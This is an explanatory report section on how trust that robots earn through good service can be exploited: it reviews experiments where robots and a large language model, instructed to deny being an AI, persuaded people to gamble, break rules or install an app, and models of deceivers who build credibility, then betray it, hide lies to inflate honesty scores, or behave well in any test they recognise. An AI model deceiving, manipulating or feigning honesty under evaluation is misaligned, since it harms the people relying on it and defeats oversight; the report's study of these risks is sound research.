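The middle stage produced the evidence that trust grew during the game. The last three columns of the table show how often players went back for another hint, instead of looking somewhere else, after they had searched where iCub pointed and found nothing.

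| Egg | Players looking for it | Followed the pointing | Went back: never finished | Went back: finished, lost stake | Went back: finished, won |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61 | 95% | 30% | 71% | 50% |
| 2 | 60 | 100% | 69% | 76% | 80% |
| 3 | 57 | 100% | 87% | 95% | 100% |
| 4 | 44 | 93% | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 38 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Players had good reason to rely on iCub more as the game went on, since its hints kept proving right. But the eggs also became harder to find and time was running out, so players may have asked for more help without trusting iCub more. The later figures for players who never finished are also less reliable, because only one of these 24 players reached the fifth egg.

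The questionnaire results are consistent with this. Winners, losers and those who never finished all rated the robot's benevolence higher after the game than before it. However, they gave the earlier ratings at home, at least two weeks before the game, after watching a video of iCub. Some of the increase may have come from meeting the robot in person, whether or not it helped them.

### Whether the help made the difference

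Earned trust cannot explain why people answered the personal questions, because iCub asked them before it had given any hints. Participants rated the questions as unintrusive (2.4 on a scale from 1 to 7) and said they would have given a person much the same answers. The consent form they had signed also promised to keep their data confidential. Five said they felt more open with the robot because a machine has no hidden motives or prejudices. Another comment was that "the robot behaves ethically, because someone ethical programmed it", and a participant at Hertfordshire said almost the same thing.

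Answers like these are still useful to a thief. But a robot that had never helped anyone could apparently have collected the same information.

The gamble came after the help, so trust could explain why players took it, but so could the terms of the bet. For a player with probability p of finding the sixth egg, the gamble was worth 15p euros on average, compared with €7.50 for stopping, so it was the better choice if p was above one half. Since 16 of the 37 succeeded, the average player would have left with about €6.49, roughly a euro less than by refusing. With so few players, the true chance of success could have been anywhere from about 29% to 59%, so it isn't certain that the robot's advice was bad.

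Players who had just found five eggs out of five also had some reason to expect a sixth. Several said they were excited and happy to keep playing, and three more minutes of the game may have been worth a euro to them. Aroyo acknowledges that the stake may have been too small to feel like a risk and that the fun of the game far outweighed the possible loss.

No group received the same offer from a screen, and no group played with a robot that gave bad hints or none, so the experiment cannot show whether the game, the robot or its hints persuaded people. The 62% who said iCub had influenced them could have been swayed by its enthusiasm, even without its earlier help. On average, players accepted the offer about a second before the robot finished speaking. They could read its words ahead on a television screen, but many evidently needed little persuading.

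The players who received the offer were also not typical of the participants as a whole. Those who never finished had relied on iCub least at the beginning and had no winnings to stake. We don't know whether they would have been as willing to follow its suggestion.

The 21 players who lost their money after taking iCub's suggestion liked the robot significantly more than before and had more trust in its ability. Winners showed no significant increase in either, though there were only 16 of them. Aroyo suggests that players felt for iCub as they would for a child who had lost a game with them. On average, they judged it to be between 11 and 12 years old. The owner of a laundry robot would probably not feel the same sympathy if it had cost her her savings, but a small loss might not put her on her guard against being exploited again.

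### The same game with a faulty robot

In *Expectations Vs. Reality*, Aroyo, Pasquali and colleagues (2021) repeated the treasure hunt with a robot that malfunctioned. iCub wished players good luck in a distorted voice, twice stopped abruptly while pointing, and replaced one spoken clue with noise. Later it collapsed with a loud electrical sound and restarted. It explained each fault afterwards to about half of the players, for instance by saying that its speaker had some problems.

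Of the 63 people in the analysis, 15 found all five eggs, and all 15 gambled. If the players in the first experiment had gambled because iCub had worked flawlessly, some of these 15 should have kept their money. Aroyo and colleagues also found no clear drop in trust compared with the first experiment. The two treasure hunts fit better with the view that people comply regardless of the robot's record than with the view that good performance earns compliance.

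However, this was a mild test, because the robot remained good at what players cared about. Its hints were still correct, and the clue that iCub garbled still appeared on the screen. Only 22 of the 63 players noticed all four faults, and some said afterwards that faults are normal in robots. Because only 15 people received the offer, the true share who would accept it from a faulty robot could be as low as about 82%.

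Players were not randomly assigned to the two experiments either. The new players were older, averaging 38, and found fewer eggs from the start, when the only fault so far was the distorted greeting. Several said the prize was much less than they earned in an hour.

Pasquali (2022), in *Social Engineering Defense Solutions Through Human-Robot Interaction*, summarises the second treasure hunt differently, reporting that trust fell among players who noticed all the faults or heard the robot explain them. This has some support, because players whose robot explained its faults rated it lower on questions about whether it was trustworthy, precise and easy to deal with (21.9 out of 28, compared with 25.0 in the first experiment). But the main trust questionnaire showed no significant difference, and all six of these players who finished the game gambled.

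### An android professor

Aroyo's thesis also describes an experiment in Japan in which a robot persuaded people to break rules without first proving useful to them. The robot was an android double of Hiroshi Ishiguro, a famous professor, and participants had seen videos and articles about his achievements. They thought their task was to assess the android as a teacher. The android asked them to do 14 things, starting with taking a seat and later including entering a forbidden area, deleting recordings from a computer and shredding papers marked confidential.

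If someone refused, the android asked up to twice more. Participants scored 1 for obeying immediately, less if they obeyed only after it asked again, and 0 if they never obeyed. The 16 people analysed averaged 90% of the maximum on requests that the group considered socially appropriate and 75% on those it considered inappropriate. They were less willing to delete data or destroy documents, which is consistent with the reluctance to carry out irrevocable requests in the Hertfordshire study.

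Participants kept obeying the android even though their ratings of its integrity fell significantly during the session. The trust they reported beforehand did not predict how much they obeyed, but the trust they reported afterwards weakly predicted it. They may have adjusted their opinion of the android to fit what they had already done. Aroyo attributes the obedience mainly to the authority of the professor and of a teacher in a classroom. The experiment did not include a robot that looked like nobody in particular, so it cannot show how much the famous face contributed.

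### A week of text messages

iCub had less than half an hour to win people over. The closest experiment over a longer period involved no robot at all. Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025), in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, studied romance-baiting, a fraud in which criminals befriend or court people online and then talk them into fake cryptocurrency investments. The researchers wanted to know whether a large language model could do the befriending.

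Researchers enrolled 32 volunteers, mostly through a university, and analysed the 22 who completed the study. Each participant exchanged text messages with two partners for seven days, spending at least 15 minutes a day on each. They believed that both partners were people. One was a university employee with six hours of training in scammers' methods. The other was an AI built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet (released in early 2025) and GPT-4o (2024). The researchers instructed the AI to deny being an AI and used software to add typing errors and delays to its messages.

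The AI followed a schedule modelled on scammers' playbooks. It began with light subjects such as food and hobbies, and on the fourth day it pretended to be ill to win sympathy. On the fifth day it mentioned helping a friend improve a productivity app. On the seventh day it sent a shortened link and asked the participant to download the app and review it. The human partner also asked the participant to install an app, but used a puzzle app and a different story.

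The AI persuaded 46% of participants (10 of 22), and the human partner persuaded 18% (4 of 22). Participants also trusted the AI more overall (p = 0.007). The difference was clearest for emotional trust, such as feeling able to confide in the partner (p = 0.004), and was not significant for reliability, such as keeping promises (p = 0.076). One participant described the AI as "a very good listener". As with the attentive robot dog, the impression of caring, which has little to do with competence, seems to have mattered most.

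The gap in compliance is less certain than it looks. Gressel and colleagues call it significant but give no p-value. Because the same people dealt with both partners, its significance depends on how many complied with both. Chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 3% of the time if all four people who installed the human's app also installed the AI's, and about 18% of the time if none of them did. The ten people who withdrew may also have liked their partners less than those who stayed. If all ten would have refused both requests, the compliance rates would be 31% for the AI and 13% for the human.

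The human partners also had much less practice than real scammers, as Gressel and colleagues point out. Ashraf (2026), in *Synthetic Trust Attacks*, cites the 46% and 18% as "direct empirical evidence that generative AI already outperforms human operators", without mentioning that the difference amounted to six people or that the operators worked for a university.

An ethics board approved the deception on condition that participants faced minimal risk. The researchers screened volunteers for severe distress, set up automatic alerts for worrying words, read the chats twice a day and had rules for stopping a conversation. The app was harmless. At the end, the researchers told all participants about the AI and offered to delete their data. They recorded no cases of harm.

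Some features of the study may also have made people more willing to comply. The partners introduced themselves as members of the study team, so participants had reason to think any request was safe. The rules banned links to outside websites, so the shortened link should have seemed suspicious, but participants could easily have taken it for one last task.

This experiment spent much longer deliberately building trust than the treasure hunt did, and its request was more serious. Installing an unfamiliar app at a stranger's suggestion can give a criminal access to a phone, whereas iCub could cost anyone at most €7.50. But no participants received the request on the first day, before any trust-building. Both partners spent a week making friends with participants, so the comparison shows that one was more persuasive than the other, but not how much the week contributed. Perhaps a friendly member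 of the study team could have persuaded just as many people within an hour. Participants also thought they were talking to a human, while the owner of a home robot knows that she isn't.

Pasquali's later work with robots doesn't fill this gap. In one experiment, iCub and virtual characters attempted social engineering on people playing an interactive story, but the aim was to detect whether players sensed the risk, not to test whether earlier help had made them more compliant.

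Real scams offer another kind of evidence. Gressel and colleagues interviewed 145 people who had worked in scam operations, most of them survivors of human trafficking. In one division in Myanmar with about 300 staff, 87% worked on contacting victims and gaining their trust. Its managers evidently believed this work was profitable, although forced labour also made it cheap.

Once victims trust their new friend, the criminals take a step that the experiment left out. Senior staff show the victims early profits on the fake investment platform and often let them withdraw real money. Victims then rely on this record of payouts when they invest larger sums. A home robot could build a similar record by ordering detergent and groceries without a mistake for several weeks before asking for access to a savings account.

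## When it pays to earn trust in order to exploit it

A scam operation that lets victims withdraw real money is paying for their trust and expects to get more back later. A thief in control of a home robot would face a similar choice every day between asking for the code now and folding more laundry first to make the owner more likely to agree. Economists have modelled such choices since the early 1980s. Their models help to explain how long a thief would wait and why a robot's good record is such weak evidence that no thief is waiting.

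### What a clean record proves

Suppose the owner thinks there is a 1% chance that whoever controls her laundry robot means to cheat her. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief, shows how much the robot's record should change her mind:

odds after = odds before × P(record | deceiver) / P(record | honest)

The fraction on the right is called the likelihood ratio. It compares the probability of the record if a deceiver controlled the robot with its probability if an honest operator did. A deceiver waiting for the right moment would have the robot fold the shirts just as well as an honest operator would, so the two probabilities are equal and the ratio is one. A 1% suspicion of deception therefore stays at 1% after 100 perfect tasks.

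The owner has good reason to think the robot is more competent. At 95% confidence, 100 tasks without a failure rule out a failure rate above about 3%. In Guo and Yang's model, which treats trust as a running estimate, every success also raises trust slightly. If she has a single overall opinion of the robot, she will also trust its intentions more, although she has learned nothing about them.

The ratio is exactly one only if the deceiver is certain to wait. If a deceiver has a 2% chance of striking each evening, the chance of 42 clean evenings is 0.98⁴², or about 43%, and her suspicion should fall from 1% to about 0.4%. But the ratio can be greater than one. Suppose an honest robot has a 60% chance of getting through six weeks without a mistake, and a deceiver that takes special care has a 90% chance. A clean record should then raise her suspicion from 1% to 1.5%.

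A robot's behavior is better evidence that it is honest when a deceiver would probably have acted differently. Folding laundry offers no temptation to steal. If the robot could have taken €1,000 unnoticed last month and didn't, that is evidence that it isn't a thief, though it could still be waiting for a chance to take €10,000.

Many owners won't examine a robot's record closely. *When to (or not to) trust intelligent machines* (2020) models trust as a mental shortcut in repeated dealings, which saves people the effort of checking what their partner did last time. An owner who takes this shortcut with a dishonest robot may miss its first small theft.

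### An enemy who behaves like a friend

*A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) gives the classic model of this problem. One agent must decide whether to trust another, who may be a friend or an enemy. An enemy would make the same promises as a friend, so only actions can show reliability. Someone becomes credible by repeatedly giving accurate and valuable information or by "performing useful services".

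An enemy who lies gains something at once but risks losing all credibility, while telling the truth helps the opponent now but keeps the chance to do more damage later. It therefore makes sense for the enemy to build credibility by telling the truth while little is at stake, then exploit it by lying when the stakes are high enough. *Reputation Pays* (Salonen and Wiberg, 1987) applies this logic to politics and espionage, where an enemy has an incentive to behave like a friend and partnerships last until one partner exploits the other's trust.

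A little uncertainty may be enough for this to work. Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, studied a game with a known end, in which players certain of each other's motives would have no reason to build a reputation. They found that a small amount of doubt about those motives could make a reputation worth building.

Sobel's theory also explains why long relationships can work without binding contracts. A company that charges an owner $499 a month can expect about $18,000 from her over three years. It would be foolish to risk that income, and its other customers, to steal €1,000. But future income only restrains people who expect a share of it, so it doesn't restrain an intruder.

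*An experiment on deception, reputation and trust* (Ettinger and Jehiel, 2021) gives an example from the Second World War of intruders exploiting credibility that others had built. After the Germans gained control of the Red Orchestra, a Soviet spy network, they used it to send information to Moscow. At first, some of this information was accurate and important, presumably so that Moscow would still trust the network when the Germans used it to mislead at a crucial moment.

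Ettinger and Jehiel tested a version of Sobel's game on students in Paris. In each of 20 rounds, a sender knew whether the right answer was 0 or 1 and sent a message to a receiver, who chose how far to rely on it and then learned the truth. One sender in five was a computer that always told the truth. The others were people who earned more the further the receiver's choice was from the right answer. The fifth round counted five times as much as any other.

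About 28% of the human senders told the truth four times and then lied in the important fifth round. They earned an average of 361 points over the five rounds, compared with 292 for people who lied earlier. Standard theory predicted that only about 14% of senders would use this tactic and that it would earn no more than lying early, because receivers who reasoned perfectly would expect a betrayal in the fifth round and become wary.

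The receivers had good reason to be wary. In every 100 pairings, about 20 senders were truthful computers and 22 were people who told the truth for four rounds and lied in the fifth. Four truthful messages were therefore followed by a lie slightly more than half the time. Yet of the receivers who had seen no lie by then, 57% kept becoming more trusting through the fifth round, and only 24% became more trusting at first and then turned cautious in the fifth. Some receivers did learn from being deceived. In the last two of their five games, 30% of those who had already met this tactic turned cautious in the fifth round, compared with 3% of those who hadn't.

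The experiment may exaggerate how willing people are to wait. Each sender had to send roughly ten true and ten false messages over the 20 rounds, so telling the truth early used up true messages they had to send anyway. In a version without this quota, which ended after the fifth round, only 5% of senders used the tactic. Ettinger and Jehiel could not explain this well with their theory. People may be more willing to wait when they give up little by doing so.

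### How long a thief would wait

An example with invented numbers shows how the cost of waiting matters. Suppose that the chance of the owner complying after t days of good service is

c(t) = 0.8 − 0.6 × 0.9ᵗ

She has a 20% chance of complying on the first day, and this rises towards 80%, quickly at first and then more slowly. The code is worth €1,000 to the thief, and each day of good service costs €5. The thief's expected gain is then

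1,000 × c(t) − 5t

Waiting one more day raises the expected prize by 60 × 0.9ᵗ euros, so waiting is worthwhile as long as the increase is more than €5, which it is until day 24. By then the chance of compliance is about 75%, and the thief can expect to gain €632 after costs, compared with €200 for asking immediately.

If a cap limits the prize to €50, the first day of waiting adds only €3 to the expected prize and still costs €5. Waiting never pays, so the thief asks at once and can expect €10. With these numbers, waiting even one day is worthwhile only if the prize is above about €83. This is one reason to cap what a single request can obtain.

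The answer also depends on how much the robot's record of good service influences the owner. The formula assumes that this record makes her much more likely to comply, but experiments have not shown this for odd requests. If the record made no difference, a thief would do best to ask on the first day. The third row of the table assumes a weak effect, with compliance rising only from 20% towards 30%.

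| Situation | Days of good service | Chance of compliance when asked | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| €1,000 prize, €5 a day | 24 | 75% | €632 |
| €50 prize, €5 a day | 0 | 20% | €10 |
| €1,000 prize, €5 a day, weak effect of record | 7 | 25% | €217 |
| €1,000 prize, free service, 2% daily risk of discovery | 15 | 68% | €500 |

If the effect is weak, the thief earns only €17 more by waiting a week than by asking at once. The thief might still wait to learn enough about the household to invent a convincing excuse.

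Good service may also cost the thief nothing, since a dishonest company earns money from it and an intruder leaves the real company to pay for it. In the simple formula, the thief then always gains by waiting another day, because compliance never quite stops rising. The risk of discovery would limit how long an intruder waits. The last row of the table assumes that the company has a 2% chance each day of finding the intruder and shutting them out, in which case it is best to strike after 15 days.

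Here, a cap on the prize limits the damage but does not remove the intruder's reason to wait. The intruder risks only the prize by waiting, so a smaller prize reduces the expected loss and the expected gain from waiting in the same proportion. With a €50 cap, the intruder would still wait 15 days but could expect only about €25.

These calculations cover only a single theft, after which the owner never trusts the robot again. But a robot that orders groceries could overcharge by a euro now and then, and the owner might think it was a mistake. *Using Privileged Information to Manipulate Markets* (Benabou and Laroque, 1992) extends Sobel's model to financial advisers whose information is sometimes wrong. Because the public can't easily tell a lie from an honest error, a dishonest adviser can manipulate prices repeatedly without being fully found out.

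If the opportunities to cheat are all about equally valuable, cheating some of the time may work at least as well as saving up trust for one big betrayal. *Dynamic Persuasion* (Arcaklioglu and Eksin, 2026) models an online seller of refurbished phones who can hide defects from buyers and has a public honesty score. When the score adjusts slowly and conditions stay the same, repeatedly building up a high score and then exploiting it earns the seller no more than lying some of the time to keep the score at one well-chosen level. Such cycles do earn more when demand is seasonal. In one simulation with large seasonal swings, the seller earned 5.4% more by building up the score as demand rose and exploiting it at the peak.

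This fits Sobel's account, in which the time to exploit trust comes when the stakes rise. For a thief using a home robot, that might be the day the owner's bonus arrives or she sells her car. If she instead made a steady stream of small purchases, the thief would do better to overcharge her occasionally.

### Robots that work out how to mislead

In these examples a human thief plans the deception, but a robot could also come to deceive people on its own while pursuing an ordinary goal. Losey and Sadigh (2019), in *Robots that Take Advantage of Human Trust*, show this with a robot and a person setting a table. Both want plates on the table, but each would prefer that the other carry them. On each of two turns, only one of them can carry plates, and can bring at most two. The robot knows how much each of them dislikes carrying plates, but the person has to infer the robot's dislike from its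 actions.

Each side's score is the number of plates on the table at the end, minus a penalty for its own effort:

score = plates − θ × (sum of squares of plates carried per turn)

Here θ is 0.2 for the robot and 0.25 for the person. If both know this, the robot carries two plates on each turn. It scores 4 − 0.2 × (4 + 4) = 2.4, and the person, who does nothing, scores 4.

Now suppose the person takes the robot's actions at face value. The robot brings one plate on the first turn, and she concludes that carrying more must be hard for it, so she fetches two herself on the second. The robot's score rises to 2.8, hers falls to 2, and the table ends up with three plates instead of four. The robot chose the actions that gave it the highest score, given how she would interpret them, though nobody programmed it to deceive her.

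A person who considers that the robot may be trying to influence her can avoid this, but only if she already has a fairly good idea of its aims. In one version, she starts out confident that carrying plates is little burden to the robot. Seeing it carry a single plate doesn't change her mind, so the robot has to carry all four. In another version, she starts out very unsure how much of a burden it is, and even perfect reasoning doesn't help. The robot brings one plate, she brings two, and she again scores 2.

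Trust here has the unusual meaning that the person believes the robot's actions aren't meant to influence her. The robot doesn't earn this belief through good service, and it exploits the belief by pretending to be less capable than it is. The example therefore shows that a robot whose aims differ from a person's can take advantage of her if she thinks it sincere, but it doesn't show that a good record makes this easier.

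Misleading someone doesn't always harm them. In a simulation by Losey and Sadigh, a robot and a simulated person pushed a table towards a goal. The robot first pulled the table the wrong way, which convinced the person that reaching the goal was a low priority for the robot, so the person took over. This left both better off than when the robot simply helped. Losey and Sadigh suggest that this could be useful in rehabilitation, where patients may leave too much of the work to a robot.

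The researchers also tested the idea on ten volunteers, who used a keyboard to balance a simulated pole on a cart. A virtual robot either helped throughout or began by tipping the pole over so that they would do more of the balancing. The second robot got people more involved, although the pole stayed upright for less time. Its goal was also to keep the pole upright, but participants mostly didn't believe this. On a 7-point scale, their belief that it had this goal averaged 3.45, compared with 5.60 for the helpful robot. Yet they felt they understood the two robots about equally well. This is limited evidence from ten people playing a harmless game, but it suggests that people may not notice when they have misread a robot's goal.

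### Pushing trust down

*Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction* (Guo, Shi and Yang, 2021) describes a robot that may manipulate a person's trust even though they share a goal. In a computer simulation, the two search 15 sites. At each site, the robot looks for threats and advises the person whether to wear heavy protective gear. Without the gear the person may get hurt, but with it the search takes longer. The person's trust follows Guo and Yang's model, with wrong advice counting twice as much as correct advice.

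The robot's best policy depends on how people behave when they don't trust it. If they ignore its advice and use their own judgement, it should advise them honestly. If distrustful people instead do the opposite of what it says, honest advice leads them to the wrong choice, so the robot does better by recommending the opposite of what it estimates to be best. This advice usually turns out to be wrong, which lowers their trust further and makes them even more likely to do the opposite.

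Very low trust is about as useful to this robot as very high trust, because both make its partner predictable. Moderate trust is the least useful. Since failures affect trust more than successes do, the quickest way to leave that middle range is often to lower trust. This is almost the reverse of a thief's strategy, and it arises only if people really do the opposite of what a distrusted robot says. Guo and colleagues cite evidence that people sometimes behave this way towards other people, but they did not test it with a robot.

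The remedy was to give the robot a bonus whenever its advice would raise trust. The bonus was large at the first site and shrank almost to nothing by the last. With the bonus, the robot gave honest advice in most situations while several sites remained. It still manipulated its partner at the last site, because there were no later sites where trust would be useful.

The bonus did little harm to the team's result when trust started high. When trust started at 0.33 on a scale from 0 to 1, the result was about 8% worse with the bonus than without it. Average trust at the end was 0.35 with the bonus and 0.22 without it, but it was 0.48 with a robot that assumed people would use their own judgement and so advised them honestly. The bonus therefore seems to have removed only part of the manipulation when trust started low.

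### Trusted or trustworthy

Rewarding a robot for being trusted does not make it trustworthy. The thief in the waiting example also wants the owner to trust the robot as much as possible, and would give it the same reward for the first 24 days. During that time, a thief's robot and an honest one could behave identically and earn the same reward.

In the simulation, the bonus worked as well as it did because only correct advice raised trust and the partner always found out whether there had been a threat. Rewarding trust therefore meant rewarding accuracy. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that their model is mainly about ability and that a fuller one could include benevolence and integrity.

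A home robot has other ways to gain trust. It could be attentive, like the robot dog that people felt they could count on even though it had searched badly. It could also hide its mistakes. Arcaklioglu and Eksin's phone seller shows how much this can distort a score. The score rises when the seller admits a defect and falls when somebody detects a lie, but an undetected lie leaves it unchanged. If the seller lies about a share u of the defective phones and buyers detect a share g of the lies, the score settles at

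score = (1 − u) / (1 − u + g × u)

A seller who lies about half of the defective phones and is caught in 30% of those lies therefore has an honesty score of 77%, although the true figure is 50%. If a company trained its robots to maximise a score like this, the robots could raise it by hiding their lies better as well as by becoming more honest.

Arcaklioglu and Eksin show that a seller gains nothing by managing the score when buyers know how many lies go undetected and can correct for them. The seller then does best by always being honest or always lying, depending on how cautious the buyers are. The owner of a laundry robot can't make this correction because she doesn't know how often a hidden misuse would be discovered.

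It would be safer to reward the robot for what it does, as judged by someone who can check. That is feasible for chores, since an inspector can look in the dishwasher. It is much harder to check in advance whether a robot would misuse a phone code, because a robot waiting for a chance to steal would behave well in any test it recognized.

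## Who could misuse a trusted home robot, and which rules apply

The thief in the previous examples was a stranger, but others could also exploit the trust that the laundry robot has earned from its owner. The company that made it could use it to sell her things. Her nephew may have the robot's app on his phone, and an employee wearing a headset can control the robot remotely. The AI model that runs it might also manipulate her without being told to. Different laws apply in each case, and legislators wrote most of them to address problems other than the misuse of earned trust.

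### A company selling through its robot

The best-documented case is a children's toy. For *Trouble in Toyland 2025*, a report from the consumer group U.S. PIRG Education Fund, Murray, Cross and colleagues (2025) tested Miko 3, essentially a tablet on wheels, with the user's age set to five. After each exchange, the robot displayed four suggestions for what to do next. The fourth sometimes opened content that requires a subscription ($14.99 a month or $99 a year), such as Disney stories, and it appeared even for families without one. The robot also gave users "gems" for every day they played with it.

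Miko 3 sometimes said goodbye without any fuss, but sometimes discouraged the testers from leaving. When one asked how it would feel if they left, it replied, "I would feel very sad if you went away". When another said they wanted to play with their friends, it started a nursery rhyme video. Murray and colleagues could not tell whether the maker had intended these responses to draw children back in. The testers were adults, so the results don't show whether children stay longer or parents pay more because of them.

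Common Sense Media (2026), a group that reviews children's media, accuses makers of AI toys of exploiting emotional attachment through subscriptions. In its poll, only 22% of parents wanted such toys to be companions, and 56% said they did not. Some indirect evidence supports the concern about spending. *Knowledge Isn't Power* cites studies in which people's one-sided attachments to media figures and artificial characters made them more likely to buy things, including on impulse.

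Companies also use home robots to collect data. Julian Fell of ABC News in Australia reported that Ecovacs was training its AI models on photos, videos and voice recordings from inside customers' homes (quoted in *Insecure Deebot robot vacuums collect photos and audio to train AI*). Ecovacs replied that its users were "willingly participating" in a product improvement programme. According to Murray and colleagues, Miko's privacy policy allows the company to store biometric data for up to three years and to share some information with unnamed advertising partners.

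Such data could make a robot more persuasive. *Understanding Persuasive Interactions between Generative Social Agents and Humans* (Vonschallen, Schmiedel and Eyssel, 2026) reviews experiments in which language models had more influence when they tailored their messages to a person's personality or political views. A robot that has done someone's laundry for six weeks and remembers their conversations has a lot of personal information it could use to tailor its messages. But nobody has documented a company using a home robot's record of good work to sell its owner something or to talk them out of cancelling a $499 subscription.

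Article 5 of the EU's AI Act comes closest to covering this kind of misuse. Since 2 February 2025, it has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only if the technique appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. The article also bans exploiting weaknesses due to age, disability or social or economic situation, under the same harm condition. Companies that break these rules risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

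The requirement of significant harm excludes a lot of manipulation from the ban. The European Commission's February 2025 guidelines on the ban give the example of a toy that rewards children for increasingly risky challenges, such as climbing on furniture. A robot that looks sad when a child leaves, or shows her a Disney story she can't open, would be much harder to bring under Article 5. The Act's preamble also says that lawful, ordinary advertising is not in itself harmful manipulation.

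Consumer law has a lower threshold, since the EU's directive on unfair commercial practices doesn't require proof of serious harm. It forbids companies to use undue influence that significantly impairs a consumer's freedom of choice. It specifically bans advertisements that directly urge children to buy something or to persuade their parents to buy it. Whether "Please open Disney Stories" falls under this ban is debatable, since the prompt doesn't mention money. The directive also treats disproportionate obstacles to ending a contract as a sign of an aggressive practice. Since June 2026, companies that sell online in the EU have had to provide a clearly labelled function for withdrawing from a contract during the cooling-off period.

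In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive practices, and a 2010 law requires companies that sell subscriptions online to offer a simple way to stop the charges. In 2025, Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle an FTC case over how it enrolled people in Prime and made cancelling difficult. That same year, an appeals court threw out the FTC's more detailed "click to cancel" rule because of a procedural error. But these subscription rules were designed for web pages. A robot could make an emotional appeal to its owner as she cancels, and the process would still be simple if it took only two clicks.

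A more specific US law, the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act, requires companies to get a parent's consent before they collect data about a child. Murray and colleagues note that in 2025 the FTC accused Apitor, a maker of robot toys, of collecting the precise locations of thousands of children without that consent. Amazon is now going further than regulators have by removing many AI toys from its store and introducing safety checks for the rest, as Ulanoff (2026) reported on 3 December in *Amazon is pulling many AI toys from its store*. Shops can act quickly because they don't have to prove that a toy broke the law.

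### Strangers in control

Strangers have already taken over robots in people's homes. In 2024, somebody took control of a Minnesota lawyer's Ecovacs vacuum, which began yelling racial slurs, according to Global News. Tom's Guide's *Hackers hijack Ecovacs robot vacuums to shout racial slurs and chase pets* describes two more cases. One vacuum chased a dog around a Los Angeles home while the hackers shouted abuse through its speakers, and another in El Paso shouted slurs at its owners until they unplugged it. It is unclear how many other homes were affected.

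These intruders gave themselves away at once, and the lawyer moved his vacuum to the garage. A patient intruder would keep quiet, let the machine go on cleaning, and might never appear in the news, so the lack of such reports is only weak evidence that there are no patient intruders.

Most of the other known security failures came to light because researchers looked for them. In February 2026, the software engineer Sammy Azdoufal was trying to steer his DJI vacuum with a games controller when he found that he had access to nearly 7,000 DJI vacuums in 24 countries. *One man accidentally gained access to thousands of robot vacuums* (Lichtenberg, 2026) says that Azdoufal could watch live video, switch on microphones and compile floor plans of strangers' homes, but he reported the flaw. DJI said it had fixed the problem about half an hour before Azdoufal showed a journalist that thousands of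 robots were still exposed, according to Malwarebytes' *Hobby coder accidentally creates vacuum robot army*. The same article says that South Korea's consumer watchdog tested six brands of vacuum and found serious flaws in three Chinese models, while Samsung's and LG's did well.

Azdoufal later investigated Eiliko, a small companion robot made by Energize Lab. Eiliko talks, which makes it more relevant to the phone code. According to TechSpot's *Eiliko robot maker Energize Lab left its entire fleet of 68,000 robots* (2026), Azdoufal could read 13 million conversations and remotely change what a reporter's Eiliko remembered and said. After he changed it, the robot told the reporter that her parents had died in a car accident and that the Earth was flat. When she cited a teacher, the robot told her to believe it instead. It still warned her not to get into a stranger's car, but in a later test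 it gave her sexually explicit commands.

The service had also written profiles of its users. One described a 52-year-old woman as someone who "has difficulty trusting family members" and was feeling isolated. A con artist might need weeks to learn that, but the service already had it on file, along with control of a robot she confided in. However, the demonstration was done on a reporter's robot with the reporter's knowledge. The reporter had bought the robot just before the first test, so the experiment doesn't show how someone who had owned one for several months would have reacted.

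Researchers have found flaws in larger robots too. IEEE RAS's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* reports a flaw that gave an attacker complete control of several Unitree humanoids and robot dogs, and could have spread from one robot to the next. Modern Robotics' *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026) describes another flaw in Unitree's G1 humanoid, which the company has largely fixed. It also describes one that let a researcher use one Shark vacuum to control another. SharkNinja fixed that flaw in July 2026, and there is no public evidence that criminals used it.

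According to Modern Robotics, a database launched on 2 December 2026 lists 255 known weaknesses specific to robots. Only 127 of them (about half) have confirmed evidence of a fix, compared with 90% of the entries for AI software. Many of the weaknesses are in machines that nobody keeps at home, and the counts don't show how often anyone attacks a household robot.

Breaking into somebody's robot is already a crime in the EU and the US. The newer European rules are aimed at manufacturers and take effect in stages.

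| EU rule | Applies from | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Security requirements under the Radio Equipment Directive | 1 August 2025 | Connected devices must protect networks and personal data, and guard against fraud if they can transfer money |
| Cyber Resilience Act: reporting | 11 September 2026 | Makers must warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw |
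| Machinery Regulation | 20 January 2027 | Safety controls must withstand foreseeable malicious attempts to create a hazard |
| Cyber Resilience Act: remaining duties | 11 December 2027 | Makers must sell products without known exploitable flaws and provide security updates, usually for at least five years |

A home robot bought for Christmas 2026 therefore comes under only the first two. The reporting duty also applies only when a malicious actor has exploited a flaw or a severe security incident has occurred. An attack like the one on the Ecovacs vacuums would have to be reported if it happened in Europe now, but a researcher's discovery that anyone could access thousands of robots might not.

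The Machinery Regulation may be less relevant to home robots than it sounds. It exempts many household electrical appliances because other safety laws cover them, so it probably doesn't apply to a robot vacuum, and whether it applies to a humanoid that folds laundry may be disputed. The regulation also deals with physical danger, which an intruder would create by making the robot swing its arm at the owner but not by making it ask for a code.

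### People with permission

A relative who set up the robot already has the password and doesn't need to break in as an intruder would. Anyone a NEO owner has trusted with their account can presumably pilot the robot remotely, as the owner can. A nephew could use the robot to look for bank statements while his aunt was asleep. If he could also make it speak, he could ask her for a passcode in the voice the robot uses to remind her about the laundry, and she might tell the robot things she would not tell him.

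No case like this is on record, but researchers have anticipated it. *Do Privacy Concerns About Social Robots Affect Use Intentions?* (Lutz and Tamò-Larrieux, 2021) lists familiar users as well as hackers among the private individuals who might misuse information from a robot. It also cites focus groups in which people raised concerns about theft and marketing with telepresence robots, which are controlled remotely. In the paper's own experiment, people were more willing to use a fictional robot when its description made it sound more privacy-friendly, even though its functions were the same. Buyers evidently care about privacy, but they can't learn from a product description what their relatives will do with the robot.

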